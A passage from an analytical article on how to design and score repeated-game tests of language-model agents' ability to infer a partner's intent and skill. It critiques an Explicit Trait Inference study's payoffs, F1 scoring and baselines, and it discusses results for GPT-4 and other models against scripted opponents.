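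| Noisy, selfish and unskilled | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.11 | Hare | −4.51 | −1.71 | Silence |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best move depends only on the opponent's ability. An agent should testify against all four skilled opponents and stay silent with all four unskilled ones. It could therefore play perfectly by counting failures, without knowing which opponents are willing to cooperate.

The best reply to a willing and skilled opponent is to testify against it, which is also awkward for a test of cooperation. Testifying against the clean version in every round earns the agent half a point more per round than staying silent, but lowers its partner's result from −0.5 to −10. Over 50 rounds, the agent gains 25 points and its partner loses 475. Abdurahman and colleagues judge each decision against the move that earns the agent the most, so an agent that returns this partner's cooperation in every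 round is marked wrong 50 times.

In the Stag Hunt, a partner's willingness and skill affect the agent's best move only through their product. The agent should hunt hare whether its partner is selfish but skilled or willing but unskilled, and in the noisy versions the average payoff from hunting stag is the same with either partner. The agent has to recognize when a partner is both willing and skilled, but it doesn't have to work out what the other partners lack. It can manage without separate ideas of intent and ability if it counts how often the partner brings down a stag, or would have if the agent had joined the hunt.

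Small changes in the payoffs would remove even this limited need for inference. Suppose the experimenter kept the same rule for failures but used the encyclopedia's values of 4 for a stag and 3 for a hare. The agent should then hunt stag only if wc is above 0.75. Even the willing and skilled noisy partner has a wc of only 0.7225, so hunting hare would be the best reply to all four noisy partners. An agent that always hunted hare would play perfectly against them without inferring anything.

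Allowing the opponent to fail also changes what an agent should do when it doesn't know the opponent's type. If all four clean types are equally likely, hunting stag earns 1.25 points on average in the first round and hunting hare earns 2. Hare is therefore the better choice for that round, even though stag is risk-dominant in the game without failures. Over 50 rounds, the agent should still try stag at some point unless it has already seen that the opponent is selfish, because with a willing and skilled opponent, stag earns 3 points more than hare in every remaining round.

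### What each piece of knowledge is worth

Another way to compare the two games is by how much an agent would earn if told the opponent's intent, ability, or both. The figures below assume that the four clean types are equally likely and that the agent plays the best move given what it was told, without learning anything from the rounds.

| What the agent knows | Points per round in the Stag Hunt | Points per round in the Prisoner's Dilemma |
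|---|---|---|
| Neither setting | 2.00 | −2.875 |
| Intent only | 2.25 | −2.00 |
| Ability only | 2.25 | −0.75 |
| Both | 2.75 | −0.75 |

In the Stag Hunt, knowing only the opponent's intent or only its ability is worth a quarter of a point, and knowing both is worth three quarters, so an agent that learns one has more reason to learn the other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that doesn't know the opponent's ability benefits from knowing its intent, because silence is a safer guess with a willing partner. Once the agent knows the opponent's ability, knowing its intent adds nothing. An agent that can see both players' points finds out in the first round whether a clean opponent succeeds, so knowing intent can help only very briefly.

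Abdurahman and colleagues write that their design ensures that the best strategy depends on both intent and capability. This is true for the Stag Hunt. It is also true for their Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs if the opponent's settings can take any value, since both w and c appear in the rule, but it isn't true for the opponents they tested in that game. Against those opponents, an agent can make better decisions by judging its partner's capability more accurately. Judging intent more accurately is also a real achievement, but it can't improve the agent's decisions once the agent knows its partner's capability.

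This problem doesn't affect the design's other strengths. The direct questions about the partner test the agent's inference even when the answer doesn't change the best move. Abdurahman and colleagues also point out that an incompetent partner requires a different response in each game, and the calculations confirm that the agent should cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma and make the safe, uncooperative move in the Stag Hunt. The uncooperative move is right in both games only when the partner is selfish but skilled. An agent that follows a fixed habit, such as always cooperating or always copying its partner's usual choice, will therefore do badly in at least one of the games.

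### Repairing the Prisoner's Dilemma

The experimenter can make intent matter in the Prisoner's Dilemma without changing any payoffs. Against an opponent that always stays silent, testifying is better only if 5c > 4.5, which means c must be above 0.9. Against one that always testifies, testifying is better if 12.5c > 4.5, so c only has to be above 0.36. When c is between 0.36 and 0.9, the best reply depends on w.

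If c is 0.6, for example, the agent should testify when 12.5 − 7.5w is greater than 7.5, or equivalently when w is below 2/3. With a partner that stays silent 85% of the time, silence earns the agent about 0.8 points a round more than testifying. With a partner that stays silent 15% of the time, testifying earns about 2.3 points more. To play well, the agent now has to judge its partner's intent, and cooperating with a cooperative partner is the better move.

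The reason is that, averaged over successes and failures, the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma for the agent:

| Agent's average points when c is 0.6 | Opponent tries to stay silent | Opponent tries to testify |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent stays silent** | −0.5 | −6.2 |
| **Agent testifies** | −2.0 | −3.2 |

The best result is joint silence, the worst is silence against a partner that testifies, and the best reply is to match the partner. These are the payoffs of a Stag Hunt. The repair removes greed, the incentive to testify against a silent partner, so an experimenter testing whether an agent resists exploiting a willing partner would still need an opponent with a c above 0.9.

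The noisy skilled opponents have an ability (c) of 0.85, which is already in the range where intent can matter. But at that ability, the best move changes only when intent (w) reaches about 0.96, and both noisy intents, 0.15 and 0.85, are below this. If Abdurahman and colleagues had combined an ability of 0.85 with an intent of 1, silence would have been the best reply.

An opponent with an ability of 0.6 fails in 40% of rounds, so an agent needs many more rounds to be sure that the opponent succeeds more often than it fails. The experimenter can reduce this difficulty by pairing 0.6 with a much lower ability, such as 0.15, and asking the agent which of the two it faces. Silence is always best at 0.15, but the best reply at 0.6 depends on intent, so the agent needs to know both ability and intent. If the best reply should switch at w = 0.5, where the study stops calling an opponent uncooperative,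 then c should be about 0.51.

Whatever the payoffs, an agent with only two moves can't have a different best reply to each of four types of partner in a single game. Even the two original games together produce only three combinations of best moves, because silence and hare are the best replies to both unskilled types. To learn more from an agent's choices about what it has inferred, the experimenter has to give it more moves or more games.

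### What several payoff tables reveal

Experimenters can also use games with different payoffs to test whether a player who hunts hare is selfish or just doubtful about its partner. Repeating the same game doesn't settle this, because the two kinds of player differ in which payoffs they respond to.

Van Baar, Nassar and colleagues (2021), in *Latent motives guide structure learning during adaptive social choice*, tested whether people can use this information. In their Social Prediction Game, participants watched a Player face a series of strangers and predicted each of the Player's choices before seeing it. Both players always earned 10 points each for joint cooperation and 5 each for joint defection. The payoffs for defecting alone and cooperating alone changed every round, so each of the 16 rounds was a new game: four each of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt, Snowdrift and Harmony Game.

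The participants didn't know that a fixed rule decided the Player's choices. A greedy Player chose the move that could bring the highest payoff. A risk-averse Player chose the move whose worst outcome was least bad. The researchers also made two artificial Players by reversing these rules.

| Player | Harmony Game | Snowdrift | Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Defects |
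| Risk-averse | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| Reversed greedy | Defects | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |
| Reversed risk-averse | Defects | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |

Every Player cooperates in exactly half of the games, so an observer who only counted cooperative moves would give each a w of 0.5 and predict no better than chance. An observer who saw only Prisoner's Dilemmas could not tell the greedy Player from the risk-averse one, because both always defect there. The Stag Hunt and Snowdrift separate them, because greed and fear favour different moves in those games. These are also the two games in which knowing an opponent's intent can change the agent's best reply.

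In the first study, 150 people predicted 59% of the choices correctly overall. They were right 87% of the time about the greedy Player, but only 56% of the time about the risk-averse one and an average of 46.5% of the time about the two artificial Players. The artificial Players' reversed rules were as simple as the human ones, so people weren't just learning which numbers went with which choices. They seem to have started with a short list of motives they expected, with greed at the top.

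The researchers' statistical models support this reading. A model that explained the Player's choices by motives fitted participants' predictions better than one that learned about each type of game separately or one that treated every game as new. In simulations, however, about a fifth of the datasets that best fitted the motive model had come from the model that learned by type of game, which weakens the evidence against that model. A separate eye-tracking study also supported this reading. People looked relatively more at the payoff for defecting alone when they watched the greedy Player, and at the payoff for cooperating alone when they watched the risk-averse one.

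People could also apply what they had learned to a different kind of game. In another experiment, they played employers deciding how much to pay to check whether the same Player was working. A greedy employee would shirk, while a risk-averse one would work for fear of being caught. Participants were willing to pay an average of $20.10 to inspect the greedy Player and $15.11 to inspect the risk-averse one. Those who distinguished more between the two earned more. In the journal version, van Baar and colleagues report four studies with a total of 501 participants.

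Observers differ in the motives they look for. *Adolescents infer latent motives to build generalizable models of others’ behavior* (Vigil-Escalera, van Baar and colleagues, 2026) tested 127 Dutch people aged 10 to 20 on the task. They recognised risk aversion about as well as greed, with 75% and 74% of predictions correct, whereas the adults had struggled to recognise risk aversion. They predicted the artificial Players with 42% accuracy, significantly worse than guessing. An observer who firmly expects human motives can be misled by a program that doesn't have them, and the same may be true of a language model, trained largely on human writing, when it has to interpret a script.

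Varying the payoffs can separate motives even when only one person makes a choice. In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) had people watch others choose between two ways of dividing money with a recipient who had no say, across a full range of possible payoffs. Choosers who kept the larger share couldn't have been guarding against the recipient's choice, because the recipient had none. Stanley and colleagues model the observer as updating beliefs about how much the chooser cares about self-interest, altruism, envy and guilt.

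Abdurahman and colleagues tested whether an agent's impression of a partner carries over from one payoff table to another. The agent played either the Stag Hunt or the Prisoner's Dilemma, formed a trait profile of its opponent, and took that profile into the other game. But the opponent had the same w in both games, so a partner that cooperated in one would cooperate equally often in the other. Van Baar and colleagues' greedy Player, by contrast, would hunt stag in every round of the Stag Hunt and testify in every round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent that had judged it cooperative in the first game would wrongly expect it to stay silent in every round of the second.

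An experimenter could build such a partner by scripting a motive instead of a rate. The program would read the payoffs, work out which move best serves its motive, and choose that move with a fixed probability, while c would still determine whether the move succeeded. The agent would then have to predict the partner's move in a new game, where counting past cooperation wouldn't be enough.

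## Scoring what the agent infers and what it does

After choosing the opponent and the payoffs, the experimenter can score the agent in three ways. Probes are questions asked of the agent during play, such as whether the opponent is cooperative. The experimenter checks the answers against the opponent's settings. A choice score compares the agent's moves with the best reply to that opponent. A payoff score measures how much less the agent earned than it could have.

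### Why one score is not enough

An agent can predict its opponent almost perfectly and still play badly. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, had eight open-weight language models play Rock, Paper, Scissors for 100 rounds against a program that made the same move every time. A win was worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. When asked to predict the program's next move, the models were right 92% to 97% of the time. Acting on those predictions would have earned at most 0.12 points a round less than perfect play. The models' actual moves earned 0.54 to 1.02 points a round less than perfect play, while random play earns 1 point less.

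The models were mostly versions of Llama 2, from 2023, and current systems may well do better. Riemer and colleagues call the ability to predict a partner literal theory of mind and the ability to adapt to one functional theory of mind. They argue that most tests measure only the first because we assume that people who can predict a partner will also use the prediction.

An agent can also play well without identifying its opponent. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a model facing an opponent that moved at random identified it correctly only 26% of the time but made the best choice 87% of the time. The model preferred to defect when it was unsure, which happened to be the best reply. Defecting was also the best reply to an opponent that always cooperated, but in early rounds the model defected only 10% to 20% of the time, as it sometimes misidentified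 its partner and reasoned its way to cooperating. Identifying the opponent and choosing well went together in most of the games, but scoring only the choices would have missed the exception.

The payoff score is useful because some mistakes lose more points than others. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Abdurahman and colleagues used, the agent loses 8 points a round by staying silent with a clean opponent that is selfish but skilled, and half a point by staying silent with one that is willing and skilled. A choice score counts these as equal errors. However, luck affects the payoff score when the opponent is noisy. The experimenter knows the opponent's settings, so they can remove most of the luck by giving each move the points it would earn on average.

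### What an F1 score hides

Abdurahman and colleagues score both probes and choices with F1, a common measure for yes-or-no classification. Suppose the probe asks whether the opponent is cooperative, and "yes" is the positive answer. A true positive (TP) is a "yes" about a cooperative opponent, a false positive (FP) is a "yes" about a selfish one, and a false negative (FN) is a "no" about a cooperative one. The formula, as given in *On evaluation metrics for medical applications of artificial intelligence*, is

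F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

A perfect score is 1 and the lowest is 0. Correct "no" answers don't appear in the formula. The table shows how this affects the scores of four invented agents that each answer 50 probes about cooperative opponents and 50 about selfish ones.

| Agent's answers | TP | FP | FN | Correct "no" answers | Share correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" to 30 probes about cooperative opponents and 10 about selfish ones | 30 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 70% | 0.67 |
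| Always "yes" | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.67 |
| Always "no" | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50% | 0.00 |
| "Yes" once, about a cooperative opponent | 1 | 0 | 49 | 50 | 51% | 0.04 |

An agent that always answers "no" and one that always answers "yes" are each right half the time, but the first has an F1 of 0 and the second has an F1 of 0.67, the same as the agent that can partly tell its opponents apart. An agent with an F1 near zero may therefore have answered "no" throughout rather than got everything wrong.

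If "no" were the positive answer, the two constant agents would swap scores. Readers therefore need to know which answer was treated as positive, but Abdurahman and colleagues don't state it for the probes or the choices. They also describe their scores as means across runs, but each run has only one opponent. If that opponent is selfish, the run can contain no true positives, and F1 is either zero or undefined however good the answers are. The result then depends on how they combined the runs.

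Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, recommend a measure that is high only when all four counts are good. It is the correlation between the agent's answers and the truth, so it runs from −1 to 1 and stays the same whichever answer is labelled positive. The first agent in the table scores 0.41 and the last scores 0.10. The formula divides by zero for the two constant agents, and researchers usually record a 0 in such cases. Publishing the four counts would be simpler, since readers could calculate whichever measure they wanted.

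### The test of Explicit Trait Inference

Abdurahman and colleagues tested Explicit Trait Inference (ETI) in both games with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight reasoning model. In each round of the 50-round games, the model reviewed the rules and the history, rated its partner on the eight traits, and wrote a few sentences of evidence for each rating. The researchers added this profile to the prompt for the model's next move. They told the model to look for dominant patterns and not to dwell on single events, but gave it no strategic rules for either game.

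The baseline was the same model, given the same kind of record. The researchers told it to reason about past moves and outcomes before choosing, but didn't ask it to rate anything. In both versions, they asked the model every round whether the opponent was cooperative and whether it was competent. These probes ran in parallel with the choice of a move, not before it.

| Measure | Prisoner's Dilemma, baseline | Prisoner's Dilemma, ETI | Stag Hunt, baseline | Stag Hunt, ETI |
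|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability probes, all opponents (F1) | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Cooperation probes, all opponents (F1) | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Ability probes, noisy opponents (F1) | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Cooperation probes, noisy opponents (F1) | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Choices (F1) | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Payoff loss, as a share of the best payoff | 135% | 78% | 65% | 15% |

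ETI does better in every row. The researchers report that all the differences are statistically significant except the one for ability in the noisy Stag Hunt. But the gain from 0.85 to 0.86 is too small to matter. In two follow-up experiments, the same ETI score was 0.88 and 0.85.

The baseline's scores of 0.06 and 0.02 do not necessarily mean a complete collapse, because an agent that answered "no" to nearly every probe about a noisy opponent would get the same scores while being right about half the time. The overall ability score is consistent with the baseline having answered this way. Perfect answers about clean opponents, pooled with "no" to nearly every probe about noisy ones, would give an F1 of 0.68, and the reported figure is 0.69.

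The baseline may have used a stricter standard than the researchers, who count an opponent as competent if it succeeds more than half the time. A model could reasonably classify a partner as incompetent for failing in 15% of rounds. ETI's instruction to look for dominant patterns pushes the model towards the researchers' standard, so some of the gain under noise could come from that instruction alone. This can't be the whole explanation, because the baseline scored 0.88 on ability in the noisy Stag Hunt without the instruction.

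ETI's own F1 score of 0.49 for cooperation in the noisy Prisoner's Dilemma isn't reassuring either, since tossing a coin would score 0.50 and always answering "yes" would score 0.67. The agent could still have been more accurate than both, because F1 ignores correct "no" answers. If it never called a selfish partner cooperative, about 66% of its answers were right, which is better than guessing but still poor for an opponent that makes the same choice 85% of the time.

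The Stag Hunt shows the widest gap between inferring and choosing. The baseline judged its partner's ability about as well as ETI did, but scored only 0.20 for its choices, compared with 0.75 for ETI. ETI may have helped because the model judged cooperation better, or because the profile led the model to use what it could already infer. The three scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

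All of these results come from one small model. In an appendix on larger models, Abdurahman and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3 on a social-deduction game and a coding task, where ETI's benefits were smaller. They did not test o3 on either repeated game, so the paper doesn't show whether a stronger model would need ETI in these games.

### Old profiles, borrowed profiles and changed partners

Writing a new profile every round takes time and computing power, so Abdurahman and colleagues checked whether the agent could reuse an old one. In one follow-up, the agent played 25 rounds, produced a profile, and began a new game against an opponent with the same settings. It kept the profile but not the record of the earlier rounds, and couldn't update the profile during the new game. In another, the agent took its final profile from the Stag Hunt into the Prisoner's Dilemma, or the reverse. In the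 last, the opponent's traits switched at round 25 of a 50-round game, for example from cooperative to uncooperative.

The table gives the F1 scores for the probes. The two columns on the right cover only the rounds after the switch.

| Probe | Baseline | Fixed profile, same game | Fixed profile, other game | Baseline after switch | ETI after switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, ability | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
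| Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Stag Hunt, ability | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Stag Hunt, cooperation | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.45 |

The fixed profiles from the same game worked about as well as profiles the agent kept updating, scoring higher on two of the four probes and lower on the other two. Agents that started with a fixed profile chose better in the early rounds, when agents building a profile from nothing had little evidence. The researchers say a continuously updated profile often needed about 25 rounds to settle. This is slow, since counting a noisy opponent's choices gives the right answer 97% of the time after five rounds.

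Profiles carried over well from the Stag Hunt to the Prisoner's Dilemma. They were less useful from the Prisoner's Dilemma to the Stag Hunt, where the ability score was 0.79, slightly below the 0.85 of a baseline agent with no profile. Abdurahman and colleagues describe the transfer of ability judgments as particularly robust, which is true compared with updated profiles but not compared with this baseline. For choices and payoffs, they report that profiles from the other game did as well in the long run as profiles from the same game, with an advantage at the start.

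ETI had the most trouble with the switch. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it still beat the baseline, but it scored far lower than with a stable partner. In the Stag Hunt the baseline judged the new ability significantly more accurately (0.71 against 0.59), the two did equally well on cooperation, and ETI made worse choices. According to the transcripts, this was because agents often kept proposing stag for several rounds after a cooperative partner turned uncooperative, and justified it with evidence from before the switch.

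Telling an agent to look for dominant patterns makes this kind of mistake likely, because the old pattern stays dominant long after the partner changes. If a clean partner cooperates for 25 rounds and then stops, cooperative choices remain in the majority until round 50, when the counts are equal. An agent that counted every round would therefore misjudge the partner for the rest of the game.

An agent that counted only the last five rounds would detect the change after three rounds. But it would misjudge stable, noisy partners about 3% of the time, however long the game lasted. Abdurahman and colleagues suggest similar fixes, such as giving recent rounds more weight, but didn't test them. They also point out that their agents had no mechanism for detecting change.

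### How to read the payoff losses

Abdurahman and colleagues say in their abstract that ETI reduces payoff loss by 45–77%, and they keep that range in the version they published in July 2026. In the introduction, however, they give 42–77%. The reported losses support 42% as the lower figure. The loss falls from 135% to 78% in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a 42% reduction, and from 65% to 15% in the Stag Hunt, a 77% reduction. The discrepancy isn't due to rounding, but it is small and doesn't change the conclusion that ETI helped.

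A bigger problem is that a loss expressed as a percentage of the best payoff is undefined when that payoff is zero. This happens in the Prisoner's Dilemma against the clean opponent that is willing and skilled, because the agent's best move is to testify, which earns 0 points every round. The paper contains no rule for this case. The researchers may have left those runs out, changed the divisor, or added up the points from several opponents before dividing.

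How the researchers computed the average loss makes a large difference. If we assume equal numbers of runs against all eight opponents, we can calculate the loss for an agent that stayed silent in every round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Its average loss would be about 101% if the researchers left out the undefined case and 167% if they added up all the points first. The baseline's loss is 135%, so this agent, which infers nothing, would do better than the baseline under the first method and worse under the second.

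Even where the percentage exists, it can rank mistakes in the wrong order:

| Mistake against a clean opponent | Points lost per round | Loss as a share of the best payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Silence with a selfish but skilled opponent | 8.0 | 400% |
| Testifying against an unskilled opponent | 4.5 | 900% |
| Silence with a willing and skilled opponent | 0.5 | Undefined |

Losing 4.5 points looks more than twice as bad as losing 8, because the best payoff against an unskilled opponent is only -0.5 points. Riemer and colleagues avoid this by measuring regret in points. For each round, they subtract what the agent earned from what the best strategy would have earned, then add up the differences. An experimenter could report regret per round for each opponent, which would also show which opponents the agent had trouble with.

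The best payoff is never zero in the Stag Hunt, so the percentages there are safer, but they are still hard to interpret without a comparison. The table below shows how two agents that never learn would score, again with equal numbers of runs against each of the eight opponents and the percentages averaged.

| Agent | Payoff loss | Choice F1, stag positive | Choice F1, hare positive | Average of the two F1 scores |
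|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always hunts stag | 66% | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Always hunts hare | 13% | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.43 |

The baseline's reported loss was 65% and its choice score was 0.20. An agent that hunted stag in every round would get almost exactly these results, if the researchers averaged the F1 scores for the two moves. If the baseline played this way, which the scores don't prove, it would have seen that its partner kept failing and hunted stag anyway. That would explain how it could judge ability well but choose so badly.

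ETI's reported loss of 15% is close to that of an agent that always hunts hare, the safe choice, because hare is the best reply to six of the eight opponents. If the researchers added up the points before dividing, that agent would lose 22%, which is worse than ETI but still far better than the baseline.

ETI probably did more than play safe. Its loss fell over the first few rounds, while the average loss of a constant hare hunter would stay level. Its choice score of 0.75 also beats the constant hare hunter's in two of the three versions of F1. But if hare was the positive move, always hunting hare would have scored 0.86. The four counts would show whether ETI did better than a constant hare hunter.

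### Comparisons that would show where the gain comes from

ETI differed from the baseline in several ways at once. Its prompt was longer, listed and defined the traits to look for, and included an instruction to use the profile to coordinate better. The model also did an extra round of analysis before each move. The probes used the same prompt as the choices, so the ETI agent could see its own ratings when the researchers asked whether the partner was cooperative, while the baseline agent had to infer this from the raw record. The experiment shows that ETI as a whole helped Qwen3-8B, but it can't show which parts were responsible.

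**A prompt of equal length without traits** would test whether the amount of analysis matters more than its content. The model could summarise the history each round in as many words as an ETI profile, without being told what to look for. If it improved as much as with ETI, the traits would be unnecessary. Another version could ask the model to describe its partner in its own words, which would separate the effect of thinking about the partner from the effect of having the right categories.

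Giving the agent a profile of a different opponent would show whether it uses the profile's content. Abdurahman and colleagues argue that the content matters because, in their other tasks, profiles written by one model helped more than those written by another, but they didn't make that comparison in the games.

Giving the baseline the opponent's true traits, w and c, before it plays would help separate bad inference from bad choice. If it still hunted stag with partners that always failed, better trait inference wouldn't fix the problem. This is probably the most useful missing comparison, because the baseline judged ability well in the Stag Hunt but chose poorly. Akata and colleagues did something similar with GPT-4, which played perfectly once they told it what the other player would do.

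In some of their games, Sobotka and colleagues gave the model partial information about its opponent. The prompt described two possible types, one that chose action A with probability 0.28 and another that chose it with probability 0.63, and left the model to work out which it was facing. An experimenter could use this design to check whether an agent fails because it doesn't know what kinds of partner exist or because it can't tell them apart. It would also remove the doubt about what counts as competent, because the agent would know the two possible probabilities, say 0.15 and 0.85.

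Comparing the agent with a simple counting rule would show how much of the task needs a language model. Over a 50-round game against the noisy opponents, a majority count of the opponent's choices or successes would be right about 98% of the time, even if it guessed in the first round and whenever the counts were tied. Its F1 would also be about 0.98, because it would make equal numbers of false positives and false negatives.

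This applies to cooperation in both games and to ability in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where ETI's scores under noise were 0.49, 0.80 and 0.71. Abdurahman and colleagues conclude that language-model agents can reliably infer others' traits. The ETI agent did improve greatly on the baseline, but it still missed a lot that a person could have caught by keeping a tally on paper.

The rule can also choose moves, by putting its estimates of w and c into the payoff table and picking the move with the higher average payoff. Riemer and colleagues included a program of roughly this kind, which learned from a table of past moves and their results. It predicted the fixed opponent's moves correctly 97.4% of the time. It earned 0.08 points a round less than a perfect player, while the best of their language models earned 0.54 less than a perfect player.

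Comparing the agent's inferences with those of an ideal observer given the same history would separate poor reasoning from poor evidence. This matters most for inferring a partner's ability in the Stag Hunt, where an agent that hunts hare sees less of what its partner can do. If the baseline hunted stag nearly all the time, it saw almost every success and failure, while an ETI agent that switched to hare saw fewer.

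ETI may therefore have a real advantage despite the nearly equal ability scores of 0.85 and 0.86, because it could have reached the same accuracy with less information. An experimenter could check this by running the ideal observer on both sets of histories, or by probing both agents about the same recorded games.

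## Using opponents that respond to the agent

A memoryless opponent treats an agent that has cooperated for 20 rounds exactly like one that has exploited it for 20 rounds, so the opponent cannot reciprocate. Testing whether an agent considers the later effects of its own moves requires a responsive opponent, whose next choice depends on what the agent did.

### Scripts that react

Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the agent's last move. Grim trigger cooperates until the agent defects once, and then defects for the rest of the game. Win-stay, lose-shift also starts by cooperating, then repeats its last move if that move earned one of the two higher payoffs and switches otherwise. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it therefore cooperates whenever both players made the same choice in the previous round.

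The table shows what an agent would earn over ten rounds under each of five plans, using the payoffs from Akata and colleagues. Each player earns 8 if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 10 and the cooperator earns 0.

| Agent's plan | Always cooperates | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger | Win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate throughout | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
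| Cooperate, but defect in the last round | 82 | 82 | 82 | 82 |
| Defect once, then cooperate | 82 | 74 | 10 | 10 |
| Defect twice, then cooperate | 84 | 71 | 15 | 79 |
| Defect throughout | 100 | 55 | 55 | 75 |

An agent that always defects against tit-for-tat gets 10 points in the first round and 5 in each of the other nine, for a total of 55. An agent that always cooperates earns 80. Defecting only in the last round earns 82, the most any plan can earn against tit-for-tat, because the script has no later round to respond in.

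The experimenter therefore has to score whole plans. If they compared each move with the single-round best reply, as they can with a memoryless opponent, they would count the first nine moves of the best plan as mistakes.

Responsive scripts also matter in the Stag Hunt. In the version from Abdurahman and colleagues, a shared stag is worth 5 points and a hare 2. If all moves succeed and a script hunts hare in the first round and then copies the agent, an agent that always hunts stag for ten rounds earns nothing in the first round and 5 points in each of the other nine, for a total of 45. An agent that always hunts hare earns 20. Against a memoryless opponent that always hunts hare, always hunting stag would earn nothing. The two opponents look identical after one round, so the agent has to risk 2 points to find out whether it can change its partner's behaviour.

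### How likely another round has to be

If the agent knows which round is last, it can defect in that round without consequences. Experimenters can remove this opportunity by ending the game at random. After every round, another follows with probability δ, the continuation probability.

Against tit-for-tat or grim trigger, an agent that always cooperates earns R in every round, which adds up to R/(1 − δ) on average. An agent that always defects earns T once and P in every later round, for an average total of T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating earns at least as much if

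δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With Akata and colleagues' payoffs, this continuation probability is 0.4. A game with that probability lasts only 1.67 rounds on average, so cooperation can be worthwhile even when the game is expected to be short.

Tit-for-tat requires a second check, because an agent can defect against it, cooperate once to restore its cooperation, and then defect again. Compared with steady cooperation, the agent gains T − R each time it defects and loses R − S in the next round. Steady cooperation is at least as good if δ is at least (T − R)/(R − S). This threshold is 0.25 here, so the first condition is stricter.

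With the conventional payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, however, the thresholds are 0.5 for grim trigger and 0.67 for tit-for-tat. If the continuation probability is 0.6, the agent should cooperate with grim trigger but alternate between defection and cooperation against tit-for-tat. Grim trigger makes steady cooperation the best strategy in shorter games than tit-for-tat does, because the agent cannot repair a defection.

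### What steady cooperation hides

The four scripts in the first table behave identically as long as the agent cooperates, so the agent must defect to tell them apart. If it defects in the first round, the unconditional cooperator still cooperates in the second, while the other three defect.

The agent's second move determines what it learns next. If it cooperated, tit-for-tat returns to cooperation in the third round, while grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift keep defecting. If it defected again, only win-stay, lose-shift returns to cooperation. This is why the same apology can lead to 74 points against one script and 10 against another.

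Experimenting can therefore lose the agent many points. Suppose the agent knows that it faces either an unconditional cooperator or tit-for-tat for ten rounds. It could defect in round 1, cooperate in round 2, and then play the best reply to the script it has identified. Compared with cooperating until the last round, this gains 16 points against the unconditional cooperator and loses 6 against tit-for-tat. The experiment is worthwhile if the chance that the opponent is an unconditional cooperator is above 27%. If the opponent turned out to be grim trigger, defecting in the first round would lose at least 27 points.

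This suggests another explanation for the 20 points that GPT-4 gave up against the opponent that always cooperated. An agent that suspected the opponent would retaliate could have had good reason to keep cooperating. The experimenter can't call this a failure of inference, because the agent never saw how the opponent responded to a defection.

Probes also need different wording, because whether an opponent counts as cooperative can depend on how the agent plays. Tit-for-tat cooperates in all ten rounds with a steady cooperator but in only the first with a steady defector. A better probe would ask what the opponent will do after each of the four possible outcomes of a round, since the experimenter can check those answers against the script.

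### Whether GPT-4 was unforgiving

None of the three hand-written opponents in the study by Akata and colleagues could respond to the agent, not even the one that defected in the first round and cooperated from then on. The researchers published a preprint in 2023 and the journal version in 2025, so the models are now old, but the results show how much a description of an agent's character can depend on the script. These are the points each model earned over ten rounds:

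| Model | Constant defector (maximum 50) | Constant cooperator (maximum 100) | One-time defector (maximum 95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 45 | 80 | 90 |
| Claude 2 | 40 | 98 | 88 |
| text-davinci-003 | 20 | 98 | 74 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0 | 80 | 72 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0 | 80 | 72 |

GPT-4 never cooperated again after the single defection, and it earned more against that script than any other model did. Constant cooperation would have earned 72 points. Llama 2 and text-davinci-002 cooperated in every round with the constant defector, so a researcher who saw only their results against the one-time defector (last column) could mistake unconditional cooperation for forgiveness.

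GPT-4's moves against all three scripts match grim trigger. Whether "unforgiving" is a criticism depends on what forgiveness would have achieved. Against the one-time defector, GPT-4 earned 90 points and its partner earned 10. If GPT-4 had cooperated throughout, their total would have risen from 100 to 154, but its own score would have fallen to 72. The prompt that Akata and colleagues print includes no instruction to care about the partner's points.

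A small change to the script would reward forgiveness. Suppose the opponent still defected first, but then copied GPT-4's previous move. The same sequence of moves, one cooperation followed by nine defections, would have earned GPT-4 50 points, compared with 72 for cooperating throughout. Both opponents would have made the same moves in the first two rounds. The experiment can't show whether GPT-4 would later have adapted to the one that reciprocated.

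There is some reason to doubt that GPT-4 was calculating its best plan. Akata and colleagues report that it did not change its behaviour in the last round or when they varied the probability that the game would continue. An agent making that calculation should have responded to at least one of these changes.

Akata and colleagues report in their preprint that GPT-4 started cooperating again in the third round when they told it that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. If it then cooperated to the end, it would have earned 74 points against the one-time defector, 16 fewer than before. The defection was part of the script, so the extra information made GPT-4 more cooperative but lowered its score. With a real partner that had defected by accident and would reciprocate GPT-4's moves, the same forgiveness could have avoided a long exchange of defections.

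### Predicting before choosing

Akata and colleagues also used the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which both players want to make the same choice but disagree about which one. In the traditional story, a couple would rather spend the evening together than apart, but one prefers football and the other ballet:

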